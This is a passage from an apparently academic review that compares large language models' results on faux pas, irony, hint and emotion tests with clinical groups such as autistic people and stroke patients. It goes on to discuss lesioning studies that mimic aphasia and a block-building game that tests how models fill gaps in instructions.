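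GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, it often replied that the story did not make this clear. Strachan and colleagues gave a point only for a plain "no", so these answers counted as wrong. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew.

They considered three possible causes. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew. It might have generated the right explanation without rating it as more likely than the others. Or it might have identified the likeliest explanation but avoided committing to it.

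To decide between them, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 improved greatly but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. So GPT-4 had made the inference and could identify the more likely explanation.

However, the right answer to the new question was always that the speaker did not know. A model that assumed ignorance every time would get a perfect score, and this could also explain how Llama 2, the weakest model on the other tests, had beaten people on faux pas. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six more stories with three endings each. In one, Michael wrote poetry and was awkward at school, and at a reunion he meets Amanda, a former classmate. She says one of three things:

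- She describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't there, which suggests that she has not recognised Michael.
- She asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way.
- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she has recognised him.

This test is much like the heater stories that Frost and colleagues gave to autistic students, because only the evidence about the speaker's knowledge changes between versions. Each model answered each version 15 times in separate chats, and 900 people answered one version each.

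GPT-4's answers changed with the ending, as people's did. Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often after the insult, but it did not distinguish the question about poetry from the question about the bar. It also reported an offensive remark in every version. Its perfect faux pas scores therefore appear to have come largely from a bias. GPT-3.5 distinguished all three endings but reported an offensive remark in 71% of the neutral stories, compared with 19% for people and 15% for GPT-4.

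GPT-4 remained more hesitant than people. In stories that gave no clue, such as the one where Amanda asked about the bar, it said it could not tell in 42 of 90 cases, while people said so in 28 of 303. GPT-4's answer seems more reasonable here.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop it making things up. This is plausible, but they had no access to its training and could not test the idea. GPT-4 may instead have answered the question literally. Nothing in the story shows whether Lisa knew about the curtains, so "it is unclear" is a defensible literal answer, but most people understand that the examiner wants the likeliest one. GPT-4 could give the likeliest answer when the question was reworded to ask for it. If so, it could infer what Lisa probably knew but failed to infer the examiner's intent. The follow-up experiments cannot separate this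 explanation from simple caution, since the new wording removes both problems.

### A second faux pas test

Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 had almost no difficulty with faux pas. They collected their data in November 2023, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three tests, each ten times in English and ten times in German. Two raters scored every answer, and the human scores came from earlier studies.

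On an adult version of the faux pas test, GPT-4 earned 92% of the points in both English and German, while GPT-3.5 earned 84% in English and 80% in German. Non-autistic adults in an earlier study had earned 95%, and adults with some autistic traits but no diagnosis had earned 89%. GPT-4 did worse in Strachan and colleagues' study, where Holl-Etten and colleagues put its score at about 60%, compared with about 90% for people.

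The wording of the prompt probably explains part of this difference. Holl-Etten and colleagues told the models to give the single most likely answer and to put themselves in the characters' shoes. These instructions work much like asking which explanation is more likely, a change that alone had brought GPT-4 to a perfect score.

The scores also measure different things. Strachan and colleagues counted only the question about what the speaker knew. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave a point for each of six questions, including who made the awkward remark and how the other person felt. A model that got the question about the speaker's knowledge wrong every time could still have earned 83%. GPT-4 earned exactly 50 of 60 points on two of the nine stories in both languages. It would get that score by missing one question in every run, but readers cannot tell from the published totals which questions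 it missed.

The two studies also scored hedged answers differently, but this is a less likely explanation. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave credit for correct answers that included a "maybe" and counted the hedges separately. Strachan and colleagues rejected uncertain answers, but GPT-4's score hardly improved when they rescored its answers and accepted any that mentioned the right explanation as a possibility. Many of its answers must have said only that the story was unclear.

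GPT-4 often hedged, even when told to choose one answer. Words such as "maybe" or "probably" appeared in 36% of its faux pas answers in English and 42% in German. In the Story Comprehension Test, a set of stories about remarks such as white lies and threats, it hedged in about 30% of its answers, compared with about 6% for people in an earlier study.

The adult faux pas test includes ten control stories in which nobody says anything awkward, but the published scores cover only the faux pas stories. Reporting a faux pas in every story would therefore not have lowered a score. Llama 2 tended to do this, and some patients with traumatic brain injury also report faux pas in control stories.

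The Social Stories Questionnaire has 30 short passages, of which ten contain an obviously hurtful remark, ten a subtly hurtful one and ten none. In English, GPT-4 found about nine of the ten obvious remarks but only three or four of the subtle ones. Its total score was 63%, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. In an earlier study, non-autistic women averaged 70%, non-autistic men 60% and men diagnosed with Asperger syndrome 50%. These averages do not show how people's errors were divided between obvious and subtle remarks, so GPT-4 may have reached a similar total with a different mix of errors.

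### Naming an emotion

In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with 51 autistic people and two groups of 54 non-autistic people. They tested the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the February 2024 version of GPT-4 once each, in Italian. Three researchers scored the answers.

One test was a 13-item Italian adaptation of the Strange Stories. GPT-4 got all 13 right, which was significantly better than the autistic group and not significantly different from the non-autistic group. GPT-3.5 got 11 right.

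GPT-3.5 made mistakes on two stories. In one, a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. GPT-3.5 correctly said that she was trying to persuade him, but when asked whether her statement was true, it replied, "We cannot determine the truth of this statement without more details," and went on to discuss animal shelters and neutering cats. This looks like the same tendency not to commit to an answer that GPT-4 had shown on faux pas. In the other story, a boy knows that his brother always lies about where things are. GPT-3.5 identified the lie but answered that the boy might still look where his brother had told him to, so it does seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion in this case. Many autistic participants also got these two stories wrong (47% and 39%).

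ChatGPT did worse on the Emotion Attribution Task, in which participants read 58 short stories and name the main character's emotion. GPT-3.5 got 53% right and GPT-4 66%. GPT-3.5 scored significantly below the non-autistic group but not below the autistic group. Both versions did worst on negative emotions, and GPT-4 still had difficulty with sadness and anger.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that emotions may be harder for a language model than beliefs and intentions, but the test's format may have contributed to the low scores. The answer key allowed one emotion per story, with its synonyms, while ChatGPT often listed three or more emotions or other states, such as frustration, tiredness and a sense of betrayal. After every story, the researchers asked it to be more precise and scored only the second answer, but many of those answers were still lists. A person who has just lost something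 may well feel sad, angry and betrayed, so a list can show a good understanding of the story and still not earn the point.

GPT-4's emotion score did not differ significantly from either human group's, although the two groups differed from each other. A single run of 58 stories was evidently too little data to show which group GPT-4 resembled.

Attanasio and colleagues also describe ChatGPT's answers as long, repetitive and sometimes beside the point, which fits the trouble with the maxim of Quantity that Barattieri Di San Pietro and colleagues found. But Attanasio and colleagues judged the style by reading the answers and did not measure it.

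### Sarcasm failed, irony passed

GPT-4 got one of five sarcasm questions right in Yakura's study but did better than adults on irony in the study by Strachan and colleagues. Five questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the small number doesn't explain the difference, because a model that understood 95% of sarcastic remarks would almost never get four out of five wrong. The model's age isn't an obvious explanation either, since both studies appear to have used versions from GPT-4's first year or so.

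The questions probably made more difference. Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker believed what she had said, from which a reader could infer that she might not have. Yakura asked what the old lady thought of the garden, and the answer "lovely" matched the literal meaning of her remark. Strachan and colleagues also let the models answer freely. When GPT-4 wrote "yes" and then explained that the speaker did not believe the remark, the researchers scored the explanation. Yakura's models had to pick one of five answers. In Sato and colleagues' later study, GPT-4o also did better on irony when it could reason before choosing an answer.

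Individual stories also differ a great deal. The Story Comprehension Test has two stories about irony, and Holl-Etten and colleagues give the points for each over ten runs:

| | Simple irony | Elaborate irony |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-4, English | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-3.5, German | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-4, German | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

GPT-3.5 appeared to understand irony better than GPT-4 on the simple story in English, but worse on the elaborate story. One model also earned half marks on the simple story in English and full marks on its German translation. Yakura's five questions could easily have included several that were unusually hard for GPT-4, so the most likely explanation is difficult items combined with a format that favoured the literal answer. Giving GPT-4 the garden story with Strachan and colleagues' question would have tested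 this directly.

### Two scores on the Hinting Task

Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, also used the Hinting Task. They found that GPT-3.5 did poorly and that GPT-4 did better but still scored below the average for healthy people. Holl-Etten and colleagues report this study's scores as 40–45% for GPT-3.5 and about 67% for GPT-4, and compare them with about 69% for people with schizophrenia in earlier work and about 80% for healthy adults. They put the Hinting Task scores in Strachan and colleagues' study at nearly 100% for GPT-4 and about 90% for people.

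The model version can explain little of this difference. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues used the 14 March 2023 version of GPT-4, and Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website in April 2023.

The scoring may explain more. In the usual procedure, the examiner follows up an incomplete answer with another question, and the participant can still earn partial credit. Strachan and colleagues left this out and counted an answer as correct only if it identified both what the speaker meant and what they wanted done. That should have made their version harder, yet both people and GPT-4 scored higher on it. The human scores differ by about ten points, which need not be due to scoring because the samples were different, but the gap suggests that a given percentage did not mean the same thing in both studies. It does not explain why GPT-4 scored below people in one study and above them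 in the other.

According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, GPT-3.5 usually gave several hypotheses about a hint, often including the right one. Strict raters may give such an answer less credit than lenient ones. If GPT-4 also hedged this way, much of the disagreement between its two scores could come from the raters. Strachan and colleagues have published all the answers they collected along with their scores, so other researchers could rescore them by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues' criteria. Until somebody does, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how well GPT-4 understood hints.

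The wording of the question affected GPT-3.5's performance. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues found that adding cues that the speaker wanted to communicate something did not help, but asking directly what the character intended did. In *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, they concluded that ChatGPT could answer questions about intentions but did not regularly mention them unprompted. Similarly, GPT-4 answered faux pas questions correctly once the wording made clear what kind of answer was acceptable. People who hint do not normally add such a question, so the scores without this help are more relevant to ordinary conversation.

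### Later models

Researchers have repeated few of these tests on newer models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (June 2026) still listed GPT-4's result for the Strange Stories. Holl-Etten and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5 after they collected their data, and that its improvement on such tests has not yet been measured.

The best replication so far is *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models and a human control group on an adapted version of the Strange Stories. The stories varied in how many useful clues they contained and whether they included irrelevant information. The older and smaller models depended heavily on the number of clues, and irrelevant details sometimes misled them. GPT-4o did about as well as people even on the hardest versions. Varying the stories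 is more informative than rerunning the original test, because a model that had only memorised the usual answers should do worse when there are few clues.

Memorisation becomes a bigger concern with each new model. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that companies may keep updating their models on newly published test items, raising scores without changing how the models work. This could have affected even the comparison between April and November 2023. The only direct evidence is mixed, and comes from a 2023 study by van Duijn and colleagues, as described by Babarczy and colleagues. Models trained to follow instructions did about as well on altered and new Strange Stories as on the originals, while models without that training did slightly worse.

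Researchers have also used GPT-4o to score people's answers on this kind of test. In *Large language models for autism*, Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025) wrote new stories about faux pas, irony, hints and white lies, and paired each with a control story. In one control, a man says that he has a headache and will take a painkiller, which is not a hint. Twenty-one people answered questions about the stories, and GPT-4o and four psychologists scored the answers. GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the psychologists', but with so few participants this does not establish that it can replace a trained rater. GPT-4o was also given the scoring instructions, and applying them is a different task from working out a hint unaided.

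Some of the research on newer models has moved from stories to games, where a model must act on its guesses about another player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people did, but it caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. Without this step, GPT-5 earned about as much as people, and it did better than they did at a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. These games contain no remarks to interpret, so they test theory of mind but not pragmatics.

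## Do the models' results match any clinical profile?

No clinical group's profile closely matches the models' results. Autism is the closest, because GPT-4 did well on metaphor and badly on sarcasm in Yakura's study, but that resemblance is based on ten questions and most other results contradict it. The table compares the profiles. "Lower" means lower than people without the condition, and an empty cell means there are no data.

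| | Autism | Right-hemisphere stroke | Schizophrenia | Models of 2023 | Models of 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional requests | same as others | | | | |
| Hints | same as others | lower, but 19 of 25 patients normal | lower (about 69%, others 80%) | GPT-4: 67% in one study, nearly 100% in another | Gemini-3.5-Flash: 97–100% |
| Metaphor | same as others with equal language ability | lower, but 13 of 25 patients normal | lower | GPT-4: 4 of 5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash: at least 90% |
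| Irony | about 50% in an act-out task; same as others in some multiple-choice tests | lower | lower (72%, others 91%) | GPT-4: 1 of 5 in one study, better than adults in another | Gemini-3.5-Flash: 95–97% |
| Faux pas | lower (men 50%, other men 60%) | | | GPT-4: far below people in one study, 92% in another (people 95%) | |

The row for conventional requests is nearly empty because the studies of stroke, schizophrenia and language models did not score stock requests such as "Can you" separately from hints. Two of the "lower" entries come from reviews that give no scores: *Pragmatic Language Disorder in Parkinson's Disease* for irony after right-hemisphere damage, and Bosco and colleagues for metaphor in schizophrenia. The faux pas figures for autism come from the questionnaire about hurtful remarks.

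Nearly every cell comes from a different test, so percentages in different cells are not comparable. The clinical columns also give group averages, while each model column mostly describes one model. The stroke average, for example, does not show that some patients had trouble only with metaphors or only with indirect requests.

### The resemblance to autism

Yakura's test was designed to identify autistic children. GPT-4's low sarcasm score resembles a finding from the French experiment by Deliens and colleagues, in which autistic participants had trouble with irony but not with requests.

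To match the profile, a model should also understand hints about as well as people do. GPT-3.5 did not, at least in Brunet-Gouet and colleagues' study. GPT-4 may have, depending on which of its two Hinting Task scores is right. But in the study that gave it the higher score, it also beat adults on irony and was weak on faux pas instead. By 2026 the best model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, no longer showed a gap between irony and indirect speech in English.

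GPT-4 resembles patients with schizophrenia only in its lower Hinting Task score, which was 67% compared with their 69%. Li and colleagues' patients failed most of the second-order false-belief questions, whereas GPT-4 made hardly any mistakes on false-belief stories, although these may have been easier. The clinical results also include nothing like GPT-4's reluctance to say what Lisa knew about the curtains.

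### What ten questions can show

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, measures how easily chance could produce a gap like the one between four correct answers out of five and one out of five. GPT-4 answered five of the ten questions correctly. If it were equally good at metaphor and sarcasm, each of the 252 possible sets of five correct answers would be equally likely.

In 25 of the 252, four of the correct answers are about metaphor and one is about sarcasm (5 × 5 combinations). In one, all five are about metaphor. Splits that favour sarcasm by as much would have been just as surprising, which doubles the count:

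*p* = 2 × (25 + 1) / 252 = 52 / 252 ≈ 0.21

Researchers usually require a *p*-value below 0.05. With five questions of each kind and five correct answers in all, only getting all five of one kind right and none of the other would meet that threshold (*p* = 0.008). The same percentages on a test twice as long, eight of ten against two of ten, would give *p* = 0.02. GPT-4's results on Yakura's ten questions therefore do not establish a split, but they do not rule one out.

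Pooling all six of Yakura's models gives 15 of 30 against 5 of 30, with a *p* of about 0.01 on the same test. That value is too low, because the test treats the 60 answers as independent when there were only ten questions and three of the models were different sizes of Llama 2. If one or two of the sarcasm questions were badly worded or unusually hard, all six models would tend to miss them, so testing more models does not make up for having too few questions.

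Even if the gap were significant, a neuropsychologist would also want to know how large it is in people without any impairment. The children in Yakura's comparison group averaged 4.1 on metaphor and 3.3 on sarcasm, so some of GPT-4's three-point gap is normal. How unusual the rest is depends on how much the gap varies from child to child, which the averages do not show.

### Harder tasks and perfect scores

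The children's scores also show that sarcasm was the harder half of the test, which raises Damasceno's objection that a gap may reflect only a difference in difficulty. If metaphor questions require a moderate amount of some general ability and sarcasm questions require a lot, weak models will fail both, strong models will pass both, and those in between will pass metaphor and fail sarcasm without having a deficit specific to sarcasm.

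The history of language models fits fairly well with the view that irony is simply harder than metaphor. In Yakura's results, larger models did better on metaphor but not on sarcasm, and three years later Gemini-3.5-Flash did well on both. But the same sequence would also appear if irony required a separate ability that developers' training methods only later began to produce, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

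When a patient does worse on one task than another, researchers usually check whether that task is simply harder by looking for a patient with the reverse pattern. In Strachan and colleagues' results, GPT-4 did better than people on irony and worse on faux pas, while Llama 2 70B showed the reverse pattern. Since each model did well on the task that the other did poorly on, neither task can be harder in general.

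Strachan and colleagues' follow-up experiments traced the faux pas scores to GPT-4's tendency to avoid committing to an answer and Llama 2's bias towards assuming ignorance. The crossover was real, but it did not arise because each model lacked a different ability. The first round of scores alone would have looked like better evidence of a dissociation than anything in Yakura's study.

Very high scores create the opposite problem by hiding real differences. A model that understands 97% of ironic remarks will get a perfect score on a twenty-item test more than half the time, so the test may not distinguish it from a model that never makes a mistake. Gemini's equal scores on irony and indirect speech therefore show only that these stories are too easy to reveal any difference, not that it handles both equally well. Harder material can reveal gaps, as Arai and Ren's most difficult questions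 did between models and people.

Ceiling effects distort the clinical figures as well. When healthy people rarely make mistakes, the cut-off for normal performance is close to a perfect score, so a patient can fall below it with a few errors. This happened with indirect requests in the Greek stroke study. To compare two abilities fairly, a test needs items on which neither healthy people nor the best models score close to perfect, and the two kinds of item must be equally difficult for people.

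### Do pragmatics and theory of mind go together in models?

Another way to test whether two abilities are separate is to see whether they vary together. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman proposed doing this for pragmatics and theory of mind across models. A model that understood irony and hints but failed at theory of mind would count against the idea that pragmatics requires theory of mind. A close link between the two would be a new kind of evidence that they involve similar computations. The researchers left the question open in 2025.

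Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, have since tested 48 open models from seven families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used 16 existing sets of pragmatic questions and 22 sets of theory of mind questions. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of *r* = 0.68, so theory of mind scores account for a little under half of the variance in pragmatic scores.

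This correlation is hard to interpret because the models differ greatly in size, and larger models do better on most tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore controlled for size and for whether a model had received further training after learning to predict text. Theory of mind scores still predicted pragmatic scores better than two language benchmarks did, one testing grammar and the other testing whether one sentence follows from another.

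This is better evidence of a link than the simple correlation, but a general ability to reason about a story could still explain it, since neither benchmark tests that ability. Some of the theory of mind questions also concern non-literal communication, so the two sets of tests overlap in content, as the Strange Stories and irony tests do in clinical research. Tsvilodub and colleagues cite as further support that average accuracy did not clearly differ between the two domains. This adds little, because the estimate was very uncertain and two tests can be equally hard without measuring the same thing.

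Frau and colleagues' comparison of seven clinical groups showed that, in people, the strength of the link between pragmatic ability and theory of mind depends on who is tested. Bambini and Lecce report that weaker pragmatic ability was associated with more difficulty understanding other people's feelings in autistic adolescents and adults, but not in people who had once had an autism diagnosis and no longer met the criteria. They also report that the link between theory of mind and metaphor fades in children towards the age of ten.

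The correlation across models is positive, as it broadly is in people, but no human figure is a suitable comparison for 0.68. Clinical researchers also have better ways to rule out general ability as an explanation. A review cited in *The Ability of Patients With Schizophrenia* concluded that general cognitive impairment does not explain the theory of mind deficit in schizophrenia. A comparable analysis of models would need tests of reasoning and memory that have no social content.

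### Inconsistent reasoning about minds

A good theory of mind score does not show that a model has one general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a May 2024 version of GPT-4o has such an understanding. They collected the answers in November 2024, so the results don't cover the models of late 2026.

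In their first task, a character stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. The prompt states what fruit is in each container, what the character believes is in each, and which fruit he likes. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Across all 243 combinations, its answers agreed best with a set of rules for a rational person who weighs beliefs, desires and effort. The task was easy in one respect, because the rules predicted the nearby box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o's answers still agreed better with the full rules than with always choosing the box.

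Muchovej and colleagues then changed the setting to a film festival. The box became a film starting in 5 minutes, the basket a film starting in 90 minutes, and the fruits became genres, so every situation in one task had an exact counterpart in the other. A model that applied the same principles to both should have made matching predictions. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only *r* = 0.48. When it worked backwards from an action, its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across settings (*r* = 0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly matched (*r* = 0.18).

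The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o agreed with itself within a single setting. If it inferred from a man's choice of the later film that he liked romance, then when told that he liked romance, it should have predicted that he would choose the later film. It often failed this check in both settings.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a theory of mind in the strict sense of a single causal model that both predicts and explains behaviour. This conclusion may be too strong, because they did not give the tasks to people and assumed that a system with a theory of mind would be almost perfectly consistent. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is also not obviously as burdensome as walking 50 steps, so some difference between the predictions might be reasonable. That would not explain the disagreement within each setting.

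These results make the correlation across models harder to interpret. If a model's reasoning about minds depends this much on the setting, its scores on theory of mind and pragmatic tests may rise together because both use familiar kinds of short stories. GPT-4o also reached about human level on irony in Sato and colleagues' study when given a summary of Grice's theory to follow. It could therefore do well on irony while reasoning inconsistently about beliefs and desires elsewhere, much as five of the Greek stroke patients had a theory of mind deficit but normal pragmatic scores.

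### Separate mechanisms inside a model

Scores alone can't show whether the mechanisms behind them are the same or separate, so some researchers have examined the models' internal workings. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, by Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, examined five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and keeping track of which object is in which box.

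For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections in the network that is enough to do the task. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from an altered sentence, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are", the connections they had left unchanged were enough for the task. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained only 0.71% of the connections.

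The models' formal circuits overlapped little. They would largely coincide if models were organised like the brain, because in people a single language network serves many aspects of language. The typical overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no shared connections and 1 means identical circuits. It was 0.11 both between a formal and a functional circuit and between two functional circuits.

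A different measure gave more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. A formal circuit typically recovered 11% on another formal task and a functional circuit 14% on another functional task, but the figures were only 1% and 5% on tasks of the other type. The tasks also formed separate formal and functional groups, except for the two about capitals, which formed their own group. In the version published in June 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, even if no single task needs all of them.

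None of this concerns intent inference directly. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning, which includes pragmatics and theory of mind, because models were generally poor at it and their method works best on tasks that a model can do. They found a separation between grammar or word meaning and functional tasks such as tracking objects. It is still unknown whether understanding irony and hints would group with the functional tasks.

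Literal competence may itself be uneven. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the information present in their internal activity. By both measures, models handled the form of language better than its meaning. Training models to follow instructions improved their answers but changed the internal information little, so a model whose scores rise after such training may not have learned much new about language.

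### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can imitate brain injury more directly by damaging a model and testing what it can no longer do. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce two kinds of aphasia this way. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar but understand relatively well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

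Wang and colleagues trained copies of two models, OLMo and OLMoE, on transcripts of patients with each condition and recorded which units contributed most to the learning. In OLMoE, each unit was an "expert", one of many small subnetworks of which only a few are active at a time. They then disabled up to 2% of the units in the original models by silencing them or replacing their learned weights with random numbers.

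Scores on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, fell as damage increased, and fell further than after random damage of the same size. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with its Broca-linked units disabled answered just "Yes", while OLMo with its Wernicke-linked units disabled replied, "You are not an AI model." The two kinds of damage lowered scores by similar amounts in OLMo, but Wernicke-linked damage lowered them more in OLMoE, which may mean that OLMoE's functions are easier to separate.

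The clinical cut-off makes these results look more dramatic than they are. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, and the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so almost any damage would have put them below the cut-off.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison by recording individual symptoms in both models and people. They damaged five models of about a billion parameters by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. The components were parts of either the attention mechanism, which determines how a model uses earlier words, or the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the damaged models' writing for symptoms of aphasia, using the Text Aphasia Battery.

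Damage to the feed-forward components more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention produced relatively more problems with fluency and word form. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning, and damage to roughly the last third of the layers had almost no effect.

The mixture of symptoms was unlike that of human aphasia. The meaning was unclear in 45% of a collection of 6,000 human texts, a sixth of them from people without aphasia, compared with 14% of the models' texts. Trouble finding words appeared in 22% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models'. The models' main problem was getting stuck repeating themselves, which happened in 43% of their texts and 11% of the human ones. In a smaller sample that speech-language pathologists had checked, 50 of 306 human texts fitted one of the classical types of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts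 did.

Some of the repetition occurred because the models always generated the most likely next word. When Roll and colleagues changed this setting, the difference between attention and feed-forward damage remained, but the repetition symptoms changed. They accept Wang and colleagues' report that some damaged models resemble certain types of aphasia more than others, but they consider the differences much larger than the similarities.

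Both studies concern the loss of literal competence, whereas pragmatic impairment affects intent inference and leaves literal competence intact. Neither study tested irony or hints, so neither could have detected a model that had lost intent inference but retained grammatical ability.

Tsvilodub and colleagues came closer in the second part of their study. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 short items modelled on brain-imaging experiments. Some items required thinking about a person's mind. In one, Tom's keys have moved while he was out, and the question is where he will look first. Others were similar but involved no mind, such as one about a printed bus schedule that has gone out of date. In 20 models, the researchers identified the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of item, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units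 whose activity differed least.

Zeroing the theory of mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than zeroing the comparison units did. Scores on the two language benchmarks did not clearly fall. At first sight this is the missing result, a model that keeps its language and loses its grasp of speakers. Several details count against that reading:

- The drop in pragmatic scores was not clearly larger than the drop in language scores. One drop was distinguishable from zero and the other was not, but the difference between them could easily have been chance.
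- Most of the harm was not specific to the chosen units. In the statistical model, pragmatic scores fell by 0.30 after zeroing the theory of mind units, and only 0.07 of that was in excess of the comparison damage. Even the full 0.30 corresponds to less than eight percentage points of accuracy.
- Performance also suffered on a task about which object is in which box, which involves no minds. The units may help models keep track of a situation in general.
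- One group of items asked whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless. Zeroing the units chosen with these items, which should be the most relevant to intent inference, did not clearly do more harm than the comparison damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling.

The method is also disputed. Tsvilodub and colleagues adapted it from an earlier study, which Hanna and colleagues criticized for two reasons. A unit's activity is seldom zero in normal operation, so forcing it to zero can disrupt a network even if the unit had nothing to do with the task. Some units are also up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, so a search for large differences in activity is likely to select them.

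So none of these studies shows a selective loss of intent inference. To show one, researchers would have to disable part of a model and find that the model missed irony and hints but still answered the literal control items, grammar questions and object-tracking questions correctly. They would also have to find that disabling an equally large part elsewhere did not impair the model's understanding of irony and hints.

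### What the comparison is good for

The best argument for comparing models with patients is that clinical patterns can help researchers choose which tests to run. For example, the clinical faux pas test includes control stories, and Strachan and colleagues needed similar neutral stories to expose Llama 2's bias. Research on autism showed that performance on conventional requests, hints and irony can differ, which is a reason to score them separately in models. An obvious first step is to fill the empty row in the table.

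The main argument against matching the models to a clinical profile is that the same score can have different causes, even among people. Difficulty understanding irony was associated with weak inhibition in people with schizophrenia, but not in the autistic participants in the French experiment. We have even less reason to assume that a model shares a cause with either group, since nobody has shown that its errors come from anything like weak inhibition.

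Hu, Sosa and Ullman illustrate the problem with the mirror test, which an animal or child passes by touching a red dot on its forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but its success would not invalidate the test for children. They argue that researchers should study how a model arrives at its answers, not only whether they match people's.

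They also warn that models can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Someone who watches a woman pick up a transparent bag of popcorn may ignore its misleading label, but a reader may assume the label matters if a written story dwells on it. A model trained to be helpful may read too much into such details and answer wrongly as a result.

Calling a model's profile "autistic" or "aphasic" would add no information to the scores and would suggest a shared cause that nobody has found. Roll and colleagues make the same point about their own symptom labels, which they use only to describe text. A clinical resemblance is more useful as a source of predictions to test. If GPT-4's sarcasm errors in 2023 had resembled autistic people's difficulty with irony, stating the speaker's preferences beforehand should have helped it, as it helped the participants in the French experiment. Yakura's questions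 did not vary whether those preferences were stated.

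## How do models act on instructions that leave something unsaid?

Most tests of intent inference ask a model what a speaker meant. An assistant also has to do something about it, and a correct explanation does not guarantee the right action. Suppose someone says "It's cold in here" to a home assistant that controls the heating. The assistant can respond in four ways:

- It can act on the intended reading and turn on the heater.
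- It can act too literally and report that the room is at 16 degrees.
- It can read in more than the speaker meant, for example by heating the whole house overnight. Filling a gap with a detail the speaker did not intend is the same kind of mistake.
- It can ask whether to turn on the heater.

A model should ask a clarifying question when the risk of a wrong guess outweighs the trouble of answering. If it asks about every remark, the user may as well do the task themselves. Multiple-choice stories cannot measure how well a model judges when to ask, because they never let it ask.

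### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this judgement with a game called Build What I Mean. The model follows written instructions to build structures from coloured blocks on a grid, and sees the correct structure after each attempt. It gets 20 instructions from a speaker called Pragmatic Pia and 20 from one called Literal Lisa. Eight of each speaker's instructions are complete, and the other 12 leave out either the colour or the number of blocks.

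An instruction might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside it. People usually infer that the two blocks should also be blue. That inference is always right when Pia gives the instructions, but for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. Everything Lisa does say is reliable, so a good builder should keep trusting her words but stop relying on what they would normally imply.

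Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. In the first experiment, the models could not ask questions but rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. With Pia, GPT-5.1 filled the gap as intended in 98% of cases, Claude in 92% and Gemini in 89%, although nobody had told them the rule.

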